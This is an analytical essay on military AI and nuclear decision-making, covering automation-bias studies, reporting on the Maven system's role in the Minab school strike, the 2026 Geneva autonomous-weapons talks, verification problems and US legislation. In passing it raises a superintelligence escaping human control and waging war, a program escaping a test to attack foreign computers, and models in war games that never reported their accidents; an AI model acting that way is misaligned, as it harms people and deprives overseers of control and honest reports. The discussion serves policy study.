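Having a human decide whether to go to war does little to protect human survival. A human has already made that decision when a state uses a superintelligence to seek domination, and people have already lost control of a superintelligence that acts for itself.

### Which danger deserves attention

Erskine and Miller think a preoccupation with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks people can do, hides dangers that already exist. They expect language models to imitate judgement so well that leaders hand over decisions to programs that have none, and they don't expect AI systems to develop surprising abilities and escape. They accept that today's AI could contribute to an existential threat only where nuclear weapons are involved.

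According to Maas and colleagues, researchers who study existential risk have concentrated on advanced future systems, usually ones developed outside the armed forces, and have paid relatively little attention to near-term military AI. Maas and colleagues set AGI aside in their chapter to fill that gap, but they write that its risks could be especially significant in a military setting and call for "caution rather than complacency".

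Part of this disagreement is about whether to count expected deaths or the chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, and that such a war would kill two billion people and have a 1 per cent chance of leading to extinction. Suppose also that a superintelligence has a 0.1 per cent chance of waging a war in that decade that kills everyone. The expected death toll is then about 20 million from the added nuclear risk and about 8 million from the superintelligence, so someone who counts deaths among people now alive should worry more about nuclear war. But the added chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent from nuclear war and 0.1 per cent from the superintelligence, so someone who cares most about whether humanity has a future would worry more about the superintelligence.

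Nuclear arsenals exist, they have produced false alarms, and AI is already entering the organisations that advise on the use of these weapons. No comparable record exists for a war with a superintelligence. People who put that danger first can reply that such a record would come too late to be useful, and that governments have had 80 years to learn how to live with nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller call claims that AGI has arrived or is about to arrive "unfounded". That forecast is contestable, but their case for attending to nuclear weapons doesn't depend on it.

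The two concerns also compete less than this dispute suggests. An agreement that made the major powers less afraid of a surprise attack would both reduce the nuclear danger and remove one reason to race for a superintelligence.

### What nuclear powers have promised

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states, namely Britain, China, France and the United States, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller describe the most important commitments:

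| Commitment | Who made it | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for nuclear-weapon states (2022) | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Nuclear decision-making |
| US nuclear planning guidance (2024) | The United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Seoul Blueprint (2024) | 61 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
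| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi (November 2024) | The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

These are political commitments rather than treaties, although Congress has put a version of the American one into law. They rule out an AI version of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built in the late Cold War. Once operators had switched Perimeter on in a crisis, it could launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with only a few people still involved, if it lost contact with the Kremlin and its sensors detected a nuclear attack. Some American commentators have called for an AI version because an enemy who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to attack. Senior US defence officials rejected the idea.

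The Biden–Xi statement matters most diplomatically, because China had not joined the other commitments in the table. It is also among the narrowest, because it covers only the decision itself and not the assessments and options that reach the leader beforehand. Both presidents could keep their word while an AI system judged whether an attack was under way, estimated how many missiles would survive it, and drafted the possible responses.

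The American guidance and the Seoul text go further, since they also cover actions critical to informing the decision. But it isn't clear what this requires. A strict reading would require a person to confirm every warning from the original sensor data, while a loose one would only require an officer to read the software's summary and pass it on. Both readings allow AI to produce the summary.

### What reaches the leader

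Erskine and Miller ask whether a leader can understand the process that produced the advice, and whether there will be only one such process. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, but 18 intelligence organisations supply the information. These organisations have a combined budget of more than $100 billion a year, often treat one another as rivals, and may each adopt their own AI tools. The president could then receive several conflicting assessments during a crisis, or a single compromise that nobody fully supports.

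Conflicting assessments would at least show that the matter was uncertain. Assessments that agreed for the wrong reason could be worse, for example if several agencies had licensed the same model or relied on the same faulty database. The president might then treat four reports as independent evidence when they all repeated one mistake.

The same applies to people who check a machine. Suppose a warning program fails to recognise one false alarm in ten, and so does the officer who reviews its output. If the officer works independently, one false alarm in 100 gets past both of them. If she accepts the program's answer without checking half the time, 5.5 in 100 get past both (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055), even though the organisation chart is the same and an officer still signs off.

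Outsiders know very little about how much AI is already used in this process. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. That use could range from advising on targets to searching maintenance manuals.

### Experiments on human checking

Automation bias can lead people either to follow a wrong recommendation (an *error of commission*) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an *error of omission*). The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, can lead people to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

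*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment designed to measure these failings in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first tried to identify an aircraft on their own. Most then received a suggestion from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, while a control group received none. The researchers varied how thoroughly the teammate had been tested or trained and how confident it was, and they randomly made its suggestion right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer. Switching from a correct identification to the algorithm's wrong one counted as automation bias.

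In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the 236 cadets who completed it with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, because it was reasonable to expect the opposite from officers, who work under time pressure and often lack the technical knowledge to see where a system might fail.

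The survey was still very different from a nuclear crisis. The cadets identified aircraft in a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. Only 45 per cent of those invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

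A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for designers of warning systems, because users have good reason to stop checking a program that has been right for ten years.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group in October 2023: officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. In this *conjoint experiment*, the officers judged hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature affected their answers. They trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers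 against the success of the mission.

Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically, contrary to what some scholars had claimed. His earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), likewise reports that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal rival. But both works concern what officers say they would trust. A colonel who gives careful answers in a survey may still approve a recommendation at three in the morning because the last 200 were fine. The finding about human control could even be a reason for concern. If officers trust a system more because a human supervises it, each of them may check it less, assuming someone else is doing so.

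### The Maven finding

The war with Iran provides better evidence about behaviour. The most serious finding concerns the missile strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that some personnel at US Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* attributes this claim to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest version.

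According to these officials, the building was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown changes to the site for almost a decade. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing such lists, but before this attack Maven did much of the work in several minutes.

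Some of the staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. They took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked, which is almost a textbook error of omission. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. A person familiar with the matter said that the company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

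AI was only one of several causes. The White House had demanded an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. The New Indian Express stresses that nothing in the reporting shows that an AI system chose to attack the school, so nobody can say whether the school would have survived if the staff had used the same bad data without Maven.

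The evidence also has a weakness, since it consists of anonymous descriptions of a report that nobody outside the government can read. The Pentagon had still not released the report in late November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). UN investigators reached a compatible conclusion about the human part of the process, finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure went beyond negligence.

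The speed of the campaign does not by itself prove that people stopped checking targets. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, with a human still in the loop. A hundred reviewers would have had only ten targets each a day. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers using Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to approve each target were probably wrong. They think the real issue was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

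Yet Minab is a warning for nuclear decisions because the mistake got through a process involving many people, traditionally including analysts, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders. A president warned of a nuclear attack would depend on a similar chain of staff and software, with far less time than the planners of the Iran campaign had.

### Human error and the case for AI advice

People made terrible mistakes long before they had AI. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live computers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and shot the plane down. On that account, more automation bias among the crew would have saved the people on board.

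Other cases favour human judgement. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, but the Soviet Union was relying on one man's good sense. Both people and machines have failed, and each has sometimes corrected the other.

The philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI could strengthen commanders' reasoning as long as it only advises. As Erskine and Miller summarise her view, AI could narrow and rank the possible courses of action, help people picture a complicated situation, and make up for human weaknesses such as exhaustion and strong emotion. For example, a leader who has been awake for 30 hours might well benefit from a program that tracks every message from the other side.

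The first of these benefits is also a danger, because a program that narrows the options determines which ones the leader never considers. Neil Renic, another contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, objects that reliance on such systems keeps leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions about war. There is also some evidence against the hope that people and machines will perform better together. Lushenko cites research in which teams of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

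Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that fatal mistakes often came from assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that only copies existing tasks would make such mistakes faster. Armed forces could ask for tools that look for reasons not to strike, but they rarely do. Palantir's new feature is a step in that direction. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. This is good advice for an air campaign, but a nuclear launch may leave nobody to learn from the check.

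Nuclear powers therefore need very few false alarms and leaders who almost never believe one. Suppose a leader receives one serious false alarm a year and wrongly acts on one in 1,000. The chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years is about 5 per cent. If AI halved the number of false alarms and nothing else changed, the chance would fall to about 2.5 per cent. But if the system's good record also made leaders three times as likely to believe and act on a false alarm, the chance would rise to about 7 per cent, even though a human still made every decision.

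## Remedies between states

A government can keep people in charge of its own warning systems and weapons, but it cannot make a rival do the same. If it slows these systems down and the rival does not, it may lose ships or airfields before its ministers have met. Each government may therefore accept limits only if the others do, which is the usual reason for arms agreements. Governments have come closest to such an agreement on autonomous weapons, so those talks are the best guide to what they would accept on the use of AI in strategy.

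### The Geneva talks of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of growing polarisation. The elements are not binding, and the group left the next step to a review conference in November.

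Many governments wanted to go further. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. In October, in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all members discuss disarmament, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. The article quotes a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

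The General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on disarmament are not binding. In Geneva, the same majority could not overrule states that objected. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted such rules drafted within a year, according to Mother Jones. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups also asked for a one-year mandate. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument.

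The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the conference by urging states to move towards a binding instrument with clear prohibitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Procedure then took up much of the week. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November. Procedure had also crowded out debate in 2025, when the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

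The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Julien Thöni, the conference's president, explained that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

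This is a modest advance on the previous mandate. United Nations (2025) records that the experts had been asked only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", but they must now develop the instrument itself. Russia, the United States and Israel could still block a binding text in 2028. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says that their opposition to a binding agreement was the main reason for the deadlock. Unless they change their minds, the likely result is either a political declaration or a binding text that adds little to existing law.

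### Why the objectors object

The governments gave their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Russia repeated that new restrictions were unnecessary. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war and wanted each state to decide how humans would control them. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different threats.

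The United States praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and argued that the group needed more time, more sessions and specialist subgroups to work out how existing law applies. The argument has some merit, because vague rules about software are easy to evade, but delay also suits a country that is already building the weapons. Earlier in the meeting, Austria had argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

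The supporters could negotiate a treaty outside this convention. After talks under it failed to produce full bans, groups of states negotiated separate treaties on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and five countries that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty. South Korea, India and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between forums, although South Africa wants a negotiating mandate. A treaty without the major military powers might still stigmatise a weapon, but it would be much less useful against strategy-selecting systems, which those powers are the most likely to build.

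### What the experts agreed and what they dropped

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, states were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, and make sure they could deactivate it in time.

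Much of the proposed treaty restates existing law, since a ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully prohibits very little that was previously legal. Its practical limits would add more to that law. In Deeks's scenario, two states' underwater vehicles escalate from sonar to jamming to torpedoes. If each vehicle had to stop after one attack and wait for an officer, the clash would probably end after one or two were lost. The treaty would narrow the gap in how the law is applied by turning a general duty into instructions that engineers can follow.

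Under the draft, a weapon was also not to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field, and states were to review modifications that significantly affected how it chose targets. In September, France listed both subjects among those missing from the final text. The United States said that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The experts therefore reached consensus without settling what should happen when a weapon receives new software after passing its review.

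The Red Cross recommends going beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others to attack only objects that are military *by nature* (ICRC, 2026). These include tanks but not bridges, which become lawful targets only if an army's use of them or their location makes them so. Software can recognise a tank far more easily than it can judge what a bridge is being used for, so this rule would keep machines from making the hardest legal judgements.

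### Whether a strong treaty would reach strategy

Even if the talks produced a binding treaty that included everything the Red Cross wants, the treaty would not cover the prime minister's AI adviser, because the adviser has no weapon. It would often cover automated self-defence, though, since underwater vehicles that return fire identify, select and engage targets.

Even then, the rules would govern how the vehicle fights, not whether the state may fight. A vehicle could correctly identify a foreign warship, sink it without harming civilians, comply with every clause and still start an unlawful war. To prevent that, a treaty would need rules about when a machine may fire first or fire back, and these would fit awkwardly in a convention on the conduct of war.

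A planning system that sends targets straight to a fleet of drones falls between these cases. The draft's definition covers "technological components" integrated with a weapon, so a lawyer could argue that the planning system is one of them. But a state could try to escape the definition by having an officer approve each target. If the system sent her 600 targets in an hour, she would have six seconds for each. The treaty would then encourage states to add a rushed approval step without changing the planning system.

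### Whether inspectors could find a breach

Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. An inspector who took one apart would find the same camera, motors and chip whether its software controlled only those 500 metres or searched for targets across a whole province. Its owner could also install more autonomous software after the inspection. Investigators might infer autonomy from wreckage or from attacks that continued while jamming cut off the pilots, but they would rarely be certain.

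A treaty between states would not stop armed groups from using autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibited them. States could still restrict sales of the hardware, though many of the parts are ordinary civilian goods.

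Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than military AI because a bomb needs a physical material that is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a state could make one bomb from roughly eight kilograms of plutonium, and its inspectors check stocks against what each country has declared. Enrichment plants and reactors take years to build. States can also agree to count weapons, but even proven methods last only as long as governments want them. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. Those inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

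A ban on chemical weapons is harder to verify, because many of the ingredients have civilian uses. Inspectors have still overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. But investigators found that Syria's air force went on using chemical weapons after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of agents. The investigators could collect soil and blood samples after an attack, but the site of a bombing would contain no evidence of whether AI advice had led a cabinet to order it.

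*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as evidence that scientific concern can produce global norms against dangerous technology. The convention may be the closest comparison, since a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a small sample, much as a ministry can copy software. But the comparison is discouraging, because the convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

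Software is easier to hide than any of these weapons. A language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Suppose a state hides a forbidden strategy-selecting system at one of 200 military sites and foreign inspectors visit ten sites at random each year. If they could recognise it on sight, they would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it in a year and a 40 per cent chance over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This assumes that the state leaves the system in place. With a few hours' notice, officials could move it, or erase it and restore a copy later.

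Inspectors could more easily confirm that a permitted system is the one the state declared. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character in the file changes. A state could deposit the fingerprint of the version it had tested, and inspectors could compare it with that of the version on a military server. A match would show that nobody had changed that copy, but the state could still be running another copy elsewhere.

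Treaties can probably limit the training of the most powerful models more effectively than their use. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can often find the data centres. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose could then check what happens inside them. But running a finished model as an adviser to one cabinet may take only a few servers. An agreement on chips could therefore slow a race for superintelligence while leaving governments free to consult the models they already have.

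This difference also affects how many countries have to join. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent an AI arms race, because one country that builds AI weapons gives every other country a reason to follow. The argument is persuasive for software that any government can download or steal, but weaker for the largest training projects, which could be restrained by an agreement among the few countries that control most of the necessary chips.

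### The General Assembly and military AI beyond weapons

The General Assembly has a separate process that comes closer to addressing strategy. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include decision-support systems. More than 150 states voted for the resolution, and Russia voted against it.

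In the resulting 2025 report, Guterres encouraged states to begin a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI. The Assembly chose the smaller step of holding informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Such meetings let governments compare views and practices but do not produce rules.

The process could in time narrow the gap in scope by stating what governments expect of systems that advise on war. It would do much less about enforcement. A request for views imposes no obligations, and even a later resolution with firm standards would not bind states or give anyone the right to inspect an advisory system. In the near term, the process could probably achieve at most an agreed vocabulary and voluntary reports on which decisions each state allows AI to inform. Those reports might be useful because a government that had publicly ruled out automatic retaliation would suffer politically if others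 discovered that it had lied.

In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. It called for humans to keep control of these systems. More than 110 states supported it, but most nuclear-armed states did not, although several of them had already made pledges on human control. This is probably because a government can interpret its own pledge as it pleases, whereas states without nuclear weapons could use a UN resolution to press for details of warning and launch systems that nuclear powers keep secret.

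### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and could cover the countries with the most advanced military AI. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Kritski and Almeida report that their officials resumed talks in May 2026.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement, which The Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides will also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Responding to a commercial program that escapes from a test and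 attacks foreign computers would require different officials than responding to a naval drone that fires on a patrol boat.

The channel addresses the danger that a government will mistake an accident for an attack, a danger no weapons treaty would remove. It is easy to accept because it does not limit what either side may build, and neither side has to inspect the other's software. A side could breach the arrangement only by staying silent. The other would notice at once, but might not know whether the silence was due to hostility, confusion or a delay in informing a minister.

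In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel works only if both governments think they can answer it without looking weak. Technical staff who exchange test messages every week might find it easier to answer than ministers who speak only when something has gone wrong.

Kritski and Almeida argue that fear could lead governments to go beyond talks, as fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control. History partly supports them. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But fear of a rival's AI is also the main reason for a government to build more of its own. Two governments are more likely to hold back if they both fear the same accident than if each fears that the other will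 succeed.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

*Confidence-building measures* are steps that reduce suspicion without reducing weapons, such as exchanging information about exercises. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends them for military AI, and adds that states should avoid boasting of an unprecedented advantage or declaring that they are in an arms race. Such language can persuade a rival that it must deploy its own systems quickly. Governments would find it hard to follow this advice completely, because they also want to look strong enough to deter an attack.

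Cold War agreements are better models than a general promise to be careful. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. A similar agreement for AI could require a state to report within minutes that one of its systems had acted outside its orders, and to say where the system was and whether anyone had stopped it.

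People would have to send the report, because the models in Payne's games had accidents in almost every game and never told their opponents. A person may also hesitate, because admitting an accident reveals a weakness. A state that attacked on purpose could claim an accident too, so the victim would want evidence that such a state would be reluctant to give. The attacker could order all its similar vehicles back to port, where satellites could count them, or hand over the records of the vehicle that fired. If it had deposited a digital fingerprint of those records with a neutral country every hour, the victim could check that nobody had rewritten them after the attack, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

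The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is perhaps an even better model. American and Soviet captains had been harassing each other's ships, and the agreement required them to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. A similar agreement for uncrewed vessels could state that active sonar alone is not a hostile act, set a minimum distance, and require a vessel to withdraw before firing in self-defence. Under these rules, Deeks's third scenario would not escalate beyond the first sonar ping.

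Rules of this kind avoid most of the software problem because they regulate only what a machine does. If a drone comes within 200 metres of a warship, the ship's crew can measure the distance and film the approach, whether the drone was steered by a human pilot, an old program or a newly updated one. The rules cannot cover decisions made in a cabinet room, which the other side cannot observe, but they can reduce the number of emergencies that reach the cabinet.

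They would close part of the gap of application by giving both sides an agreed meaning for moves that their machines might otherwise misread. Large navies have reason to support them, since their own ships are at risk. A state that uses swarms of cheap drones to wear down a stronger opponent has less reason, because it may want close and confusing encounters.

### A binding rule on the resort to force

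The most direct remedy for automated war would be a treaty barring any state from using force against another unless a person with legal authority has decided to do so. Several nuclear powers have made this promise about nuclear weapons, and the treaty would extend it to all weapons.

It would need an exception for weapons such as the guns that ships already carry to fire automatically at missiles a few seconds away, because no navy would give them up. The exception could follow the minimum-force limit that Deeks and colleagues recommend for automatic responses. A machine could shoot down the incoming missile by itself, but a person would have to order any attack on the ship or base that launched it.

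The treaty would close a gap in the scope of the law on automated self-defence, since the UN Charter does not require a human to make the decision. It would do very little about the AI adviser, because the prime minister in the test case did decide to order the strike and so would have complied in full.

To constrain leaders who use AI when deciding whether to go to war, an international rule would have to cover how they decide. States could attach it to an existing duty, because Article 51 of the UN Charter already obliges them to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. They could require the report to list the evidence for an imminent attack that did not come from an AI system, and the alternatives that ministers had rejected. A government might lie, but officials would know that a leak or a later inquiry could expose it. The requirement might also make ministers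 ask for independent evidence before a strike, when it could still change their minds.

Opposition would be strong. Russia insists that states should choose their own forms of control, and the United States has resisted binding rules on weapons, a much less sensitive subject than a president's deliberations. States that fear a surprise attack would also object that an enemy could kill the people authorised to respond. A treaty could let leaders name deputies in advance, but a government that feared losing all of them at once might still want a machine to respond as a last resort.

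Other states could sometimes detect a breach of the basic rule from the speed of a response. If a base launches missiles at a foreign port two seconds after a radar warning, no minister can have considered the launch. A ten-minute delay would not prove that a person made the decision, because programmers can make software wait. Timing also cannot show whether a leader weighed the options or approved the first recommendation on the screen.

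### A universal peace treaty

Carayannis and Draper go further and propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty, under which states would commit not to declare or engage in war with one another, especially nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war enhanced by AI or a superintelligence. They also propose a Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention to deal with the technology. They hope the treaty would restrain states that are developing superintelligence, and that it might influence a superintelligence itself if it tended to conform to the norms of the people around it.

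The proposal has the advantage of covering every war, whether an AI system recommended it, started it or had no part in it. But the UN Charter already prohibits the use of force, so the proposal would add little to what is already banned. States also renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Germany, Italy and Japan all joined, yet all three were waging wars of conquest by 1940. The Pact did help prosecutors after 1945 argue that aggressive war was a crime, so a new treaty might likewise influence later trials and public opinion more than a leader's decisions in a crisis.

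Anyone can detect a war, but that would not settle who had broken the treaty. No state would give up self-defence, so a government that bombed its neighbour because of a false warning would claim that it had complied. The companion convention would be the hardest to verify, because a cyber weapon is valuable only while it stays secret. A state that showed inspectors the flaw it planned to exploit would make its own weapon useless.

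A promise of peace also would not solve the commitment problem that a race for superintelligence creates, so Carayannis and Draper's treaty would have to limit the shift in power as well as forbid war. Limits on chips and large data centres are probably the easiest to verify by inspection, but the countries that own most of this hardware would have to agree to them while they still believed they were ahead.

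The idea that a treaty could influence a superintelligence assumes that the system would treat the treaty as a guide to conduct and not as evidence of what people would like it to believe. The system might do so if developers trained it to respect agreements, but then the influence would come from the training, which developers could begin before every state had signed.

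## Remedies within states and companies

A government can limit its own use of AI without a treaty. Its legislature can pass a law, its purchasing officials can reject a system that fails a test, and its ministers can change how they take advice. Companies can also refuse to sell their models for some purposes. Enforcement should be easier than between states, because a parliament or a court can demand records that no foreign inspector would see. But many of the people who would enforce these limits work for the government that wants the system, or hope to sell to it.

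### American law on nuclear decisions

Congress sets much of US defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1638 of the 2025 act declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central passage, which includes among these safeguards the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is a deliberate step, such as entering a code, without which the weapon will not launch.

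This provision is weak. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its title as a "Sense of Congress", a form that Congress normally uses to express an opinion rather than to create a duty. The principle also protects only the steps that follow the president's decision. If software wrongly reported an attack and the president ordered a launch, officers could carry out the order by hand without violating the principle. The Pentagon's 2024 planning guidance is broader because it covers the actions that inform the decision, but a president can change guidance without asking Congress.

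American courts usually avoid disputes between Congress and the president over the use of force, so congressional committees would have to do most of the enforcing, by holding closed hearings or withholding money.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much firmer language into its draft of the act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed earlier that month. The draft would therefore still allow a president to choose from strike plans that an AI program had written.

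For other weapons, the draft explains what the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09) should mean in practice. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. Most of the text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

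The committee also wants a central store of incident reports, which Breaking Defense (2026) lists among the draft's main AI provisions. The store would include near misses, which may be its most useful part for systems that give advice. If officers reject 99 bad recommendations for every one they follow, a ministry that investigates only disasters learns from one bad recommendation in 100.

The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Arms Control Association reports a proposed two-thirds budget cut for the office that would have to check whether systems work against an adversary that adapts. Congress could therefore write strict testing rules but leave too few people to carry them out.

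The House draft is looser than the Senate version. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the Senate version, though far more detailed, does not address waivers. Under the existing directive, the deputy defence secretary can let a weapon skip the normal review for urgent military need. The act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of a waiver, giving its reasons and expected duration, but does not require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

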